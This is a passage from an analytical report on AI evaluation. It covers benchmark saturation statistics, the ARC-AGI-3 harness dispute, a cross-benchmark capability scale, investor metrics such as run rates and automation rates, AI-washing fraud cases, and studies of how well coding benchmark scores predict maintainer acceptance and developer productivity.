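The one-point gap is smaller than its own standard error. A 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −1.8 to +3.8 points, so either model could be better. A tester would need about 4,000 items to distinguish a gap of this size from chance.

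Comparing the models item by item doesn't justify the ranking either. In the most favourable case, the second model solved everything the first did, plus five more items. If the models were equally good, each of those five items would be equally likely to favour either one, and all five would favour the same model one time in 16. Researchers usually want that probability to be below 1 in 20. In practice, each model also tends to solve some items the other misses, which makes the evidence weaker.

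### Measuring saturation in 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks, drawn mostly from developers' reports and highly cited papers. It also analysed 14 properties of the benchmarks, such as age, number of items and whether the test data were public. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are bunched together well below that level, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because a better kind of model may spread them out again.

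The study calculates a saturation index in five steps:

1. Take the best score and the fifth-best score.
2. Calculate the standard error of each, but use the square root of the number of items in place of the number itself.
3. Combine the two into a standard error for the difference.
4. Divide the gap between the scores by that standard error to get R.
5. Calculate exp(−R²), which is 1 if the scores are equal and approaches 0 as they spread out.

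For example, a benchmark might have 500 items, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 91%. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, which gives a standard error of 7.6 points for the difference between the two scores. R is then 4/7.6, or about 0.53, and the index is 0.76, which the study counts as high because it is at least 0.7.

The square root changes the index a lot. Akhtar and colleagues used it because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have dominated the results. But with all 500 items in the formula, the standard error is only 1.6 points, R is about 2.5 and the index falls to 0.002, which would count as very low in the study. When the researchers repeated the analysis with full item counts, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same band out of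 five. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the headline count of 29 benchmarks out of 60 with high or very high saturation.

The index also measures only how close together the scores are. If the five best models all scored 3%, the index would be 1, even though the benchmark would be stagnant and far from solved.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. The share with a high saturation index was 42.9% among benchmarks released within the past two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old. In a joint analysis of the properties, age and the number of items had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of items is partly built into the index, since more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index.

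In the study, benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, but the comparison is uncertain because the types of benchmark differed so much in age. One of the study's examples of a durable benchmark was ARC-AGI, but its original version has since become saturated. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries tied at 98.5% on it by November 2026. Expert curation may delay saturation, but it didn't prevent it in this case.

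### Hidden test data

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public test data and those with private data, and concluded that secrecy alone does not protect a benchmark. This is surprising because leaked answers can raise scores, so we would expect benchmarks with hidden answers to last longer.

However, the study can't rule out that secrecy greatly reduces the risk of saturation, because it compared 56 public benchmarks with only 4 private ones. If half of all benchmarks were saturated and secrecy made no difference, all four private benchmarks would still escape saturation one time in 16, so even finding none of them saturated would have been weak evidence that secrecy helps. If secrecy halved the risk to 25%, at least two of the four would still be saturated about 26% of the time, and the private benchmarks would look no better than the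 public ones. The study's finding that multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks saturate at similar rates is better supported, because it had 28 of one and 31 of the other.

Models can also reach the top of a hidden test without a leak if its tasks closely resemble published ones that developers have imitated in training. To prevent this, *ARC-AGI-3* published only 25 of its games and kept 110 private, with rules that overlap little with those of the public games. Its predecessor had about ten public tasks for every private one.

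Keeping test data private can also make scores better evidence of ability, even if it doesn't make a benchmark last longer. A saturation index doesn't measure this benefit. For example, models might reach 95% on a private benchmark and a leaked one in the same year, because they can do the tasks on the first and have seen the answers to the second.

### Why scores level off

Scores can level off because models have mastered the tasks, because they have memorized leaked answers, or because errors in the answer key limit the score. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A chart of scores over time could look the same in all three cases.

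Testers need other evidence to tell the causes apart. New questions can expose memorized answers. If all the best models fail the same question and give the same answer, testers should check the answer key. A model that scores 99% when 5% of the key is wrong must be matching some of the wrong answers, which suggests that it has seen them. The audits of SWE-bench Verified pointed to a similar problem, since models passed many tasks with faulty tests.

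Akhtar and colleagues looked for a link between saturation and known flaws, such as leaks and wrong answers. The 40 benchmarks with documented flaws were more often saturated than the other 20, but they were also older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9. Flaws may speed up saturation. Older benchmarks may also have been built less carefully, or critics may have had more time to find their flaws.

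These differences matter to governments that write particular benchmarks into their rules. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn that such rules often can't be updated as fast as benchmarks become outdated. They consider saturation on a flawed benchmark the worst case, because it makes people wrongly confident that a question about capability has been settled.

### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

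ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and how to win. Ten people tried each game, and the makers kept only the games that at least two of them could finish on first sight.

A player's score depends on how many actions it takes. For each level completed,

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

where the human figure comes from a typical person who completed the level, and a cap limits the credit for beating it. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that finished only the first level of every game, with twice as many actions as a person, would score 0.25 × 1/15, or about 1.7%. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%.

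The scores stayed low at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. At that point the benchmark was stagnated. Then scores rose very quickly:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
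| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores for the last two models come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both 2026). ARC Prize doesn't label the harness in its list of results, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the adapted run, so the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 presumably comes from an adapted harness too.

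ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two harnesses differ. On the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on reasoning effort, and at least 96.7% on the adapted one. The adapted run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. Many failures on the standard harness therefore seem to come from losing earlier reasoning rather than from an inability to work out the games.

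OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this in August. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI said that a benchmark always measures a model together with its setup, and ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs a standard setup without company-specific settings. Both have a point, because the adapted score matters to customers who will use OpenAI's memory features, while the standard score shows how models compare when they all get the same minimal help. ARC Prize now publishes both, but anyone measuring progress should still use one setup. The standard score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which is a huge improvement, but comparing 7.8% with Astra's adapted score of 99.9% would credit the new model with the effect of the new setup.

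ARC-AGI-3 is saturated on the adapted harness but not on the standard one. The choice of harness also changes which of the two November leaders is ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2.3 points on the adapted harness and trails by about 9 points on the standard one. Each of the 55 games in the test set is worth about 1.8 points, so its lead on the adapted harness amounts to little more than one game.

There is good evidence that much of the rise is real. On the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it can't have won by trying moves blindly. It kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact notation that it made up as it played. A model that had memorized the solutions would also need few actions, but the scored games are private. Training on imitations of the games is harder to rule out, and the benchmark's makers had worried about it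 from the start. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that the model has human-level general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations.

### One scale for many benchmarks

When models reach the top of a benchmark, researchers usually move to a harder one, which makes it difficult to follow progress over several years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI now publishes a version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

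The method comes from educational testing, where students may sit different exams. Suppose one model has taken an easy and a medium benchmark, and another has taken the medium one and a hard one. Their shared results on the medium benchmark make it possible to compare them, and to estimate how much harder the third benchmark is than the first. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

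Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Its example compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4, WeirdML (slope 0.08) and ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). The last two rows below apply the formula to stronger models.

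| Capability | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

When a model's capability score rises from 140 to 150, its ARC-AGI score rises by 47 points. A rise from 160 to 170 adds only about 4 points on ARC-AGI, but 11 on WeirdML. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains this difference by how much the items on a benchmark vary in difficulty. Items of similar difficulty separate models finely within a narrow range of capability, while items of very different difficulty cover a wide range less precisely.

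Ho and colleagues found that the best models' scores on the combined scale rose each year by about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also found that progress nearly doubled in speed starting around April 2024. The second result is less certain, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

The scale has several limits:

- **It needs unsaturated benchmarks.** Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof", but that holds only as long as someone keeps adding harder tests.
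- **Small errors matter near the top.** On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the difference between 97% and 99% corresponds to about 5 points of capability, a quarter of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. A few wrong answers in the key could hide or create a difference that large.
- **New benchmarks may look too hard.** When almost every model scores near zero, the data say little about how much better a model must be to succeed. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests.
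- **One number hides specialization.** Claude models did better than the scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

The scale is also affected by leaked test questions and differences between test harnesses, because both affect the scores used to build it. It works better for tracking progress over years than for choosing between two new models.

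### Rankings that outlast scores

Moritz Hardt told Quanta Magazine in October 2026 that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. He defends them because they can rank models correctly even when the scores are misleading. If a new test lowers every model's score by about ten points, a researcher can still tell which method works best.

The best historical evidence comes from a replication of ImageNet, the image classification benchmark. Researchers had competed on the same test photographs for years, and might have been choosing methods that happened to suit those photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each point of improvement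 on the old test corresponded to slightly more than one point on the new test. If years of competition had only fitted models to the old test, the newest and highest-scoring models should have lost the most.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) traced most of the fall in accuracy to the way the replication had selected its photographs, and estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. This strengthens Hardt's argument, because the ranking of the models held even though the selection error made the scores hard to compare.

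The result only partly carries over to language models. Most of the ImageNet models had learned from the same photographs, so differences in their scores mainly reflected differences in method. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and some prepare their models for a benchmark's tasks much more than others. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found that newer models beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing power, but that the advantage largely disappeared once every model had practised on the same relevant examples. They suggest giving all models that practice before ranking them, but outsiders cannot train most of the leading models.

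Leaks can also change a ranking, because they don't affect all models equally. Baidu's model fell from first to last of four when researchers marked its leaked items wrong. Large differences in ability are more likely than small ones to show up in a ranking despite such problems.

Even without leaks or special preparation, a ranking can be expected to hold on new items only if the scores are far enough apart. If two models score 60% and 75% on 500 items, they would almost certainly finish in the same order on 500 new items of the same kind. Two models that score 94% and 95% would swap places about three times in ten.

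## Figures shown to investors

A start-up raising money for an AI product rarely relies on benchmark scores alone. It may also show investors a demonstration, the share of work the software does without human help, the number of users, the value of signed contracts, or the run rate, which is revenue from a short period scaled up to a full year. All of these can be accurate and still be weak evidence of what the product can do.

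### Charts and demonstrations

A hypothetical start-up that sells invoice-processing software would probably show investors the benchmark score of a model that another company built. The score measures how that model did on the benchmark's items in one harness, not how the start-up's product handles invoices. The start-up also chooses which benchmarks to show and how to chart them. If the vertical axis starts at 90%, the bar for a score of 95% is a quarter taller than the bar for 94%.

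A demonstration shows that the product did a task at least once, but not how often it fails. Suppose the software gets a difficult invoice right in 30% of attempts, and the company films ten attempts and shows only a success. The chance that it has one to show is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

A demonstration can also hide how much help the system had. In December 2023, Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to chat with a person and react to live images. In one scene, a hand made the gestures of rock, paper, scissors, and the model named the game. Google's developer blog explained that the model had received still pictures of the gestures and a written prompt that hinted it was a game. Google said that the prompts and answers were real and that it had shortened them. The model could recognize the game with this help, but the video made it look faster and less reliant on help than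 it was.

Investors learn more if they supply the tasks themselves. If the software correctly processes five invoices drawn at random from an investor's own files, its true success rate is unlikely to be below 55%, because software with a 55% success rate would get all five right only about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). By the same standard, one success rules out only rates below 5%.

### Automation rates and user counts

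An automation rate is the share of tasks that software completes without human help, and it depends heavily on what the company counts as a task. If an invoice takes ten steps and a worker always has to do the last one, the software does 90% of the steps but finishes no invoices, so the company could report a rate of 90% or 0%. The hours of human work per invoice would be more useful to an investor who wants to know what each new customer will cost. An automation rate also doesn't measure accuracy, so a program that approved every invoice without checking it would have a rate of 100%.

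A user count measures a product's reach. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports more than 1 billion weekly active users for ChatGPT. Someone who asks one question and gets a wrong answer typically adds as much to the count as someone who uses the product all day. The total can also hold steady while users leave, if enough new users arrive. The share of January's new users who are still active in June would be better evidence that people find a product useful.

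ChatGPT's users are also not necessarily paying customers, since it has a free tier supported by advertising. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes a report that the company now wants its staff to focus on short-term revenue instead of adding users. That would put staff under pressure to raise revenue, much like the pressure to raise benchmark scores that makes those scores less informative.

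### Contracted revenue and run rate

Contracted revenue is money that customers have agreed to pay. Suppose a client signs a three-year, $3.6 million contract for the invoice software, with the first six months free and a right to cancel when they end. The start-up might report $3.6 million in contracted revenue that day, before the software has processed any invoices, and still be paid nothing if the client cancels. The contract shows what the client expected of the product, whereas a renewal after three years of use would be evidence of how it performed.

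A run rate is based on money the company has already earned, but over a short period:

run rate = revenue in the period × 365 / days in the period

Annualized revenue is a reasonable way to show how much a fast-growing company earns now, since its revenue over the past year may be far below its current rate. But it assumes that the period used for the calculation was typical and that customers will keep buying at the same pace.

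Reuters' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. The Daily Upside's *As Costs Mount OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win* cites CNBC's sources as saying that the company's actual revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion. The two numbers are compatible. If annualized revenue rose steadily from $6 billion to $20 billion over the year, it averaged $13 billion, almost exactly the actual revenue. An investor who mistook the $20 billion for the year's revenue would have overestimated that revenue by about half.

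### A run rate from Cyber Monday

In early December 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at an industry event that advertising in ChatGPT had reached an annualized run rate of $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday period (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The rise came after Cyber Monday, November 30, when shops spend heavily on online advertising.

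Divided by 365, $3 billion a year is about $8.2 million a day, and $2 billion is about $5.5 million. The difference is $2.7 million a day. What it adds to a year's revenue depends on how long the higher pace lasts:

| Days at the higher pace | Added to the year's revenue |
|---|---|
| 1 | $2.7 million |
| 30 | $82 million |
| 365 | $1 billion |

EconoTimes doesn't specify the period behind the $3 billion, and it treats the durability of the pace as unverified. The period matters a great deal. If OpenAI multiplied up a single day, sales on that day only had to be 50% above normal. If it used 30 days, of which 29 were normal, then sales on Cyber Monday must have been

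30 × 1.5 − 29 = 16

times their usual level, which seems unlikely. So either the period was very short, or advertisers were spending more on other days too.

The earlier figure of $2 billion is a more reliable measure of the business. It is still impressive, because OpenAI had announced a run rate of $1 billion only on August 31, less than 200 days after the ads launched. OpenAI had received much less than $1 billion from ads by then. If the run rate had climbed steadily from zero over 200 days, the total would have been about $270 million.

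None of these figures measures how well ChatGPT answers questions. Advertisers pay for attention, and they can value a billion users without knowing how often the model is right. They may also be trying something new. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that several days before the August announcement, advertising agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results from the ads. Repeat purchases by those agencies' clients would be a better test of the ads than the first $1 billion.

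### Two ways to count the same sales

Run rates from different companies may not be comparable even when they cover the same month. In September 2026, investors widely believed that OpenAI's total annualized revenue was close to $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. Technology shares fell on the day of the news.

*OpenAI澄清年化营收* (李, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, explains the gap by citing the *Financial Times*. Some investors had estimated OpenAI's revenue using the method of its competitor Anthropic, but the two companies account differently for sales through cloud providers. For example, if a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company passes $60 on to the developer, one developer might record $100 in revenue and treat the $40 the cloud company keeps as a cost,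 while another might record $60 for the same service.

On this account, the higher number never came from OpenAI. But KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, cites a source describing the new figure as a drop from what OpenAI had signalled earlier.

How expensive an investment looks depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. OpenAI was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to 李. That is 20 times annualized revenue if annualized revenue is $70 billion, 28 times if it is $50 billion, and 40 times the roughly $35 billion that OpenAI has projected for all of 2026.

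### What a securities filing adds

Anthropic gave investors a more complete set of figures in the fall, when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, covered its draft S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before such a sale. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

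Quarterly revenue covers three months of sales, so one good day hardly affects it. If OpenAI's ad business normally brings in $2 billion a year, it makes about $500 million a quarter. A single Cyber Monday with sales 50% above normal would raise the quarter's revenue by about 0.5%, but it would raise a run rate based on that day by 50%.

A filing also puts costs next to revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit in the previous one, and its quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. A run rate of $68 billion, which is four times the quarter's revenue, shows neither the loss nor the slowdown. Investors can also sue companies that make false statements in such filings, which gives companies a reason to be careful.

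Even with filings, cloud sales make it hard to compare one company's revenue with another's. A filing also contains no more information than a run rate about which tasks the models did well for paying customers.

### Misleading figures and alleged fraud

A run rate based on an unusual day can mislead people without being false. Friar reportedly mentioned both the holiday spike and the lower figure from before it, so her listeners could discount the $3 billion. A headline with only the larger number would be more misleading, though equally true. Under US securities law, a literally true statement can be unlawful if it leaves out a fact investors need to avoid being misled. To prove fraud, the authorities generally must show that the omission or falsehood mattered to investors and that the person responsible acted knowingly or recklessly.

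AI washing, which means overstating to investors or customers what a product's AI does, ranges from loose marketing to crime. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false and misleading statements about their use of AI. They paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The company Nate made a shopping app meant to let people buy from any online shop with one tap, and it told investors that AI completed the purchases. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege that he claimed automation rates above 90% when the real rate was effectively zero, and that workers in a call centre in the Philippines completed the orders by hand. Nate had raised about $42 million.

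Prosecutors allege that Saniger knew people were doing the work and hid it from investors, which they have to prove in court. Their case doesn't depend on how an automation rate should be calculated, a question on which companies can honestly disagree, as the invoice example shows.

The alleged deception at iLearningEngines, a company that sold AI software for training employees, concerns its sales. The company reported revenue of about $420 million for 2023, and an indictment alleges that at least 90% of it was fabricated. As with Nate, an indictment is not a finding of guilt.

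The US Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) announced another such indictment. It charges Joanna Smith-Griffin, the chief executive of an AI start-up, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft.

An investor in iLearningEngines could have tried to confirm its sales with customers and banks. The same check might not have exposed a problem at Nate, because its customers were real and many presumably got what they had ordered. Someone would have had to check how Nate completed the orders, for example by submitting several hundred at once, at night, and seeing whether processing slowed down.

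### Whether revenue proves ability

Defenders of AI companies often answer doubts about benchmarks by pointing to sales. They argue that customers can see whether a product works and would stop paying if it didn't, so continued sales show that it works.

This is a good argument about repeat purchases, and a weaker one about first purchases. Suppose an investor thinks the invoice software is equally likely to save a customer work or not. Suppose also that 90% of customers renew if it saves them work, while 30% renew even if it doesn't, perhaps because nobody gets round to cancelling. One customer's renewal should then raise the investor's confidence that the software saves that customer work from 50% to

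0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

A first purchase depends more on the sales pitch. If 50% of the companies that would benefit from the software buy it, and 40% of those that wouldn't benefit also buy it, the probability that a buyer benefits is only about 56%, up from 50% before the purchase. These percentages are invented, but the order is probably right for most business software.

The argument also depends on customers being able to judge the results. A company that buys a coding assistant can see whether the assistant's programs run, but a person who asks for tax advice may not discover a mistake for years, and may renew the subscription in the meantime.

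Prices also affect sales. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* (2026) describes a billing mistake at the launch of GPT-6.2 that gave most users an unintended discount. When OpenAI corrected the mistake, it told subscribers they would reach their usage limits 40% faster on GPT-6.2 Astra and 25% faster on GPT-6.2 Sol. Some subscribers may now buy extra credits or a more expensive plan, which would raise revenue without any change in the models' abilities.

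*OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price of a thousand ad views in ChatGPT fell from $60 to $25 within weeks. Earning $1 billion a year takes about 17 billion views at the old price and 40 billion at the new one. Revenue could therefore grow while each view became worth less than half as much to advertisers.

In the first few months of sales, many buyers may only be curious about a new product. Hidden human labour is the hardest of these problems to detect from sales, because even repeat purchases don't show that the software works. If the allegations about Nate are true, someone who used the app every week had good evidence that the service was useful, but none that its AI could shop.

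These objections are weaker against Anthropic's revenue. It grew twelvefold in a year, and curiosity is unlikely to explain $17 billion in a quarter. Selling below cost can't explain much of it either, since revenue covered about 97% of the company's operating costs, although particular products may still have been sold at a loss. The best explanation is that many customers find the models useful, but that doesn't show the models can do any particular job reliably. A test on paid freelance tasks measures this more directly, because someone checks the finished work.

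### When revenue is weak

Low revenue also doesn't prove that a model lacks ability. Ammon News, citing the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources, reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That was almost the same as two months earlier and below the company's projections, even though OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 on November 17. The article suggests that customers may not have adopted the new models as quickly as OpenAI had hoped.

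Even if that is right, it is little evidence of what the models can do. They had been on sale for less than two weeks, and the billing mistake had lowered what many people paid to use them. Existing subscribers who got better answers still paid the same monthly fee, and most people on the free tier could add revenue only through advertising. Customers may also have preferred a competitor's model that was even better, or one that was cheaper and good enough.

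Profits at the companies that buy AI are an even less direct measure of the models' ability. McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, that 37% of the companies it surveyed saw any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This figure is fair evidence against the claim that AI has already made most companies more profitable, but it doesn't show that the models failed at the work or stopped improving.

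The 37% figure counts companies that had an effect, so it wouldn't change if the effect doubled at each of them. It also depends on what managers notice. If the invoice software saves each accountant an hour a day and the company keeps the same staff, the accounts may show no gain. Competition can hide a gain too. If every firm in an industry uses the software to halve the cost of processing an invoice and then lowers its prices by the amount saved, profits don't change even though the software worked.

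## How well scores predict real work

A benchmark's predictive validity is how well its scores forecast results outside the test. To measure it for a coding benchmark, a researcher could record the scores of ten models, let companies use the models for three months, and check whether the higher-scoring models finished more of the work. Such studies are slow, and the models are often out of date by the time the results appear. Most of the evidence is less direct. Zhu's comparison of economic benchmarks, for instance, used only scores from one leaderboard, so it doesn't show whether any of the benchmarks predict how well models do professional work.

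A benchmark score can predict which model will do better at work without predicting how much of the work it will do. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on a benchmark and fix 20%, 30% and 45% of a company's bugs. The scores put the models in the right order, but a manager who expected the best one to fix 90% of the bugs would find that it fixed only half that many.

Scores often overstate usefulness because real work takes longer, comes with vaguer instructions and has to meet more requirements than a test checks. A benchmark item ends when the tests pass, but an engineer with the same bug may first have to find out what the person who reported it meant, and then has to write a fix that colleagues can maintain. A test can also be harder than the job. OpenAI points out that people in public projects wrote the bug reports and fixes for one another, often over a long exchange of messages.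 A benchmark includes only one report from that exchange, and the model can't ask anyone for clarification.

In some benchmarks, the agent talks to a customer played by another model. *Measurement Without Validity* describes a study of retail tasks in which agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Tests with them overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones.

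### How errors accumulate

Suppose a job takes 20 steps, an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing the job correctly is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An agent that would score 95% on a test of single steps therefore completes only about one job in three.

The research institute Ai2 (2026) tested agents on a benchmark that gives them a research idea and requires a working program and a report. Its best agent often completed 60% to 70% of the required steps but completed only 3% of the tasks perfectly. If each step had an independent 65% chance of success, the chance of completing an eight-step task perfectly would be about 3%.

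The calculation assumes that a mistake is final, but an agent can run its code, see an error message and try again. If it notices and repairs 80% of its mistakes, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of finishing the job rises to

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If an agent can't repair its mistakes and its errors are independent, raising its accuracy per step from 95% to 96% would increase its chance of completing a 20-step task only from 36% to 44%. The ability to recover from mistakes can therefore matter more than a slightly better first attempt. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the things that were still difficult for leading systems.

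Mistakes are also rarely independent. An agent that misreads the instructions at step 2 may get every later step wrong. At the same average error rate, this concentrates mistakes in fewer jobs and leaves more jobs without any, so the overall success rate can be well above 36%. Testers can't measure the size of either effect by testing single steps, so they have to run whole jobs.

METR tests how long a task AI models can complete, measuring a task's length by the time people need for it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of the tasks that leading models could complete had been doubling every four months. If a model made errors at a constant rate per step and could not recover from them, it would have to halve that rate to handle tasks twice as long. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities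 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks and reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

### Code that passes the tests

Even when an agent finishes a task, the result may not be good enough to use. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a public software project accepts, to review code that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The newest of the models was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects and reviewed 296 changes for 95 of its 500 bugs. Of those changes, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

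Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with a gap of 35 points before the adjustment.

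Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke other code, which is a separate problem from the faulty tests that OpenAI's audits found. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Volunteers who have to maintain a project for ten years have good reason to care about those flaws, but a company that needs to run a script once might not.

The study doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a change after a review. METR expects that better prompts would solve many of the code quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model tested dates from 2025, so halving the 95% that Claude Fable 5 scored in 2026 would not reliably estimate its acceptance rate.

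It is unclear whether acceptance is catching up with test scores. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores did, but this difference was only weakly significant. When METR looked only at models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) is more favourable, calling the benchmark a reliable proxy for coding ability. Its main evidence is that most people its author meets at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI systems. This is good evidence that the systems are useful, and it is compatible with METR's result because an engineer who gets a poor change can ask for a better one, which METR's reviewers could not do. The score can therefore rise along with usefulness even if it poorly estimates how many changes a maintainer would accept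 without revision.

### Developers who felt faster

METR has also measured whether AI saves developers time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and chance decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then calculated

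change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before the study, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

The best models of the time solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. An earlier experiment found that AI made developers 56% faster, but their task was to write a basic web server, which closely resembles much of the models' training data. The developers in METR's trial were experts on large projects with strict standards, so there was less that AI could help with. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that the slowdown they found applies to other settings or later models.

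In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) published the results the following February, covering more than 800 tasks:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people pickier.

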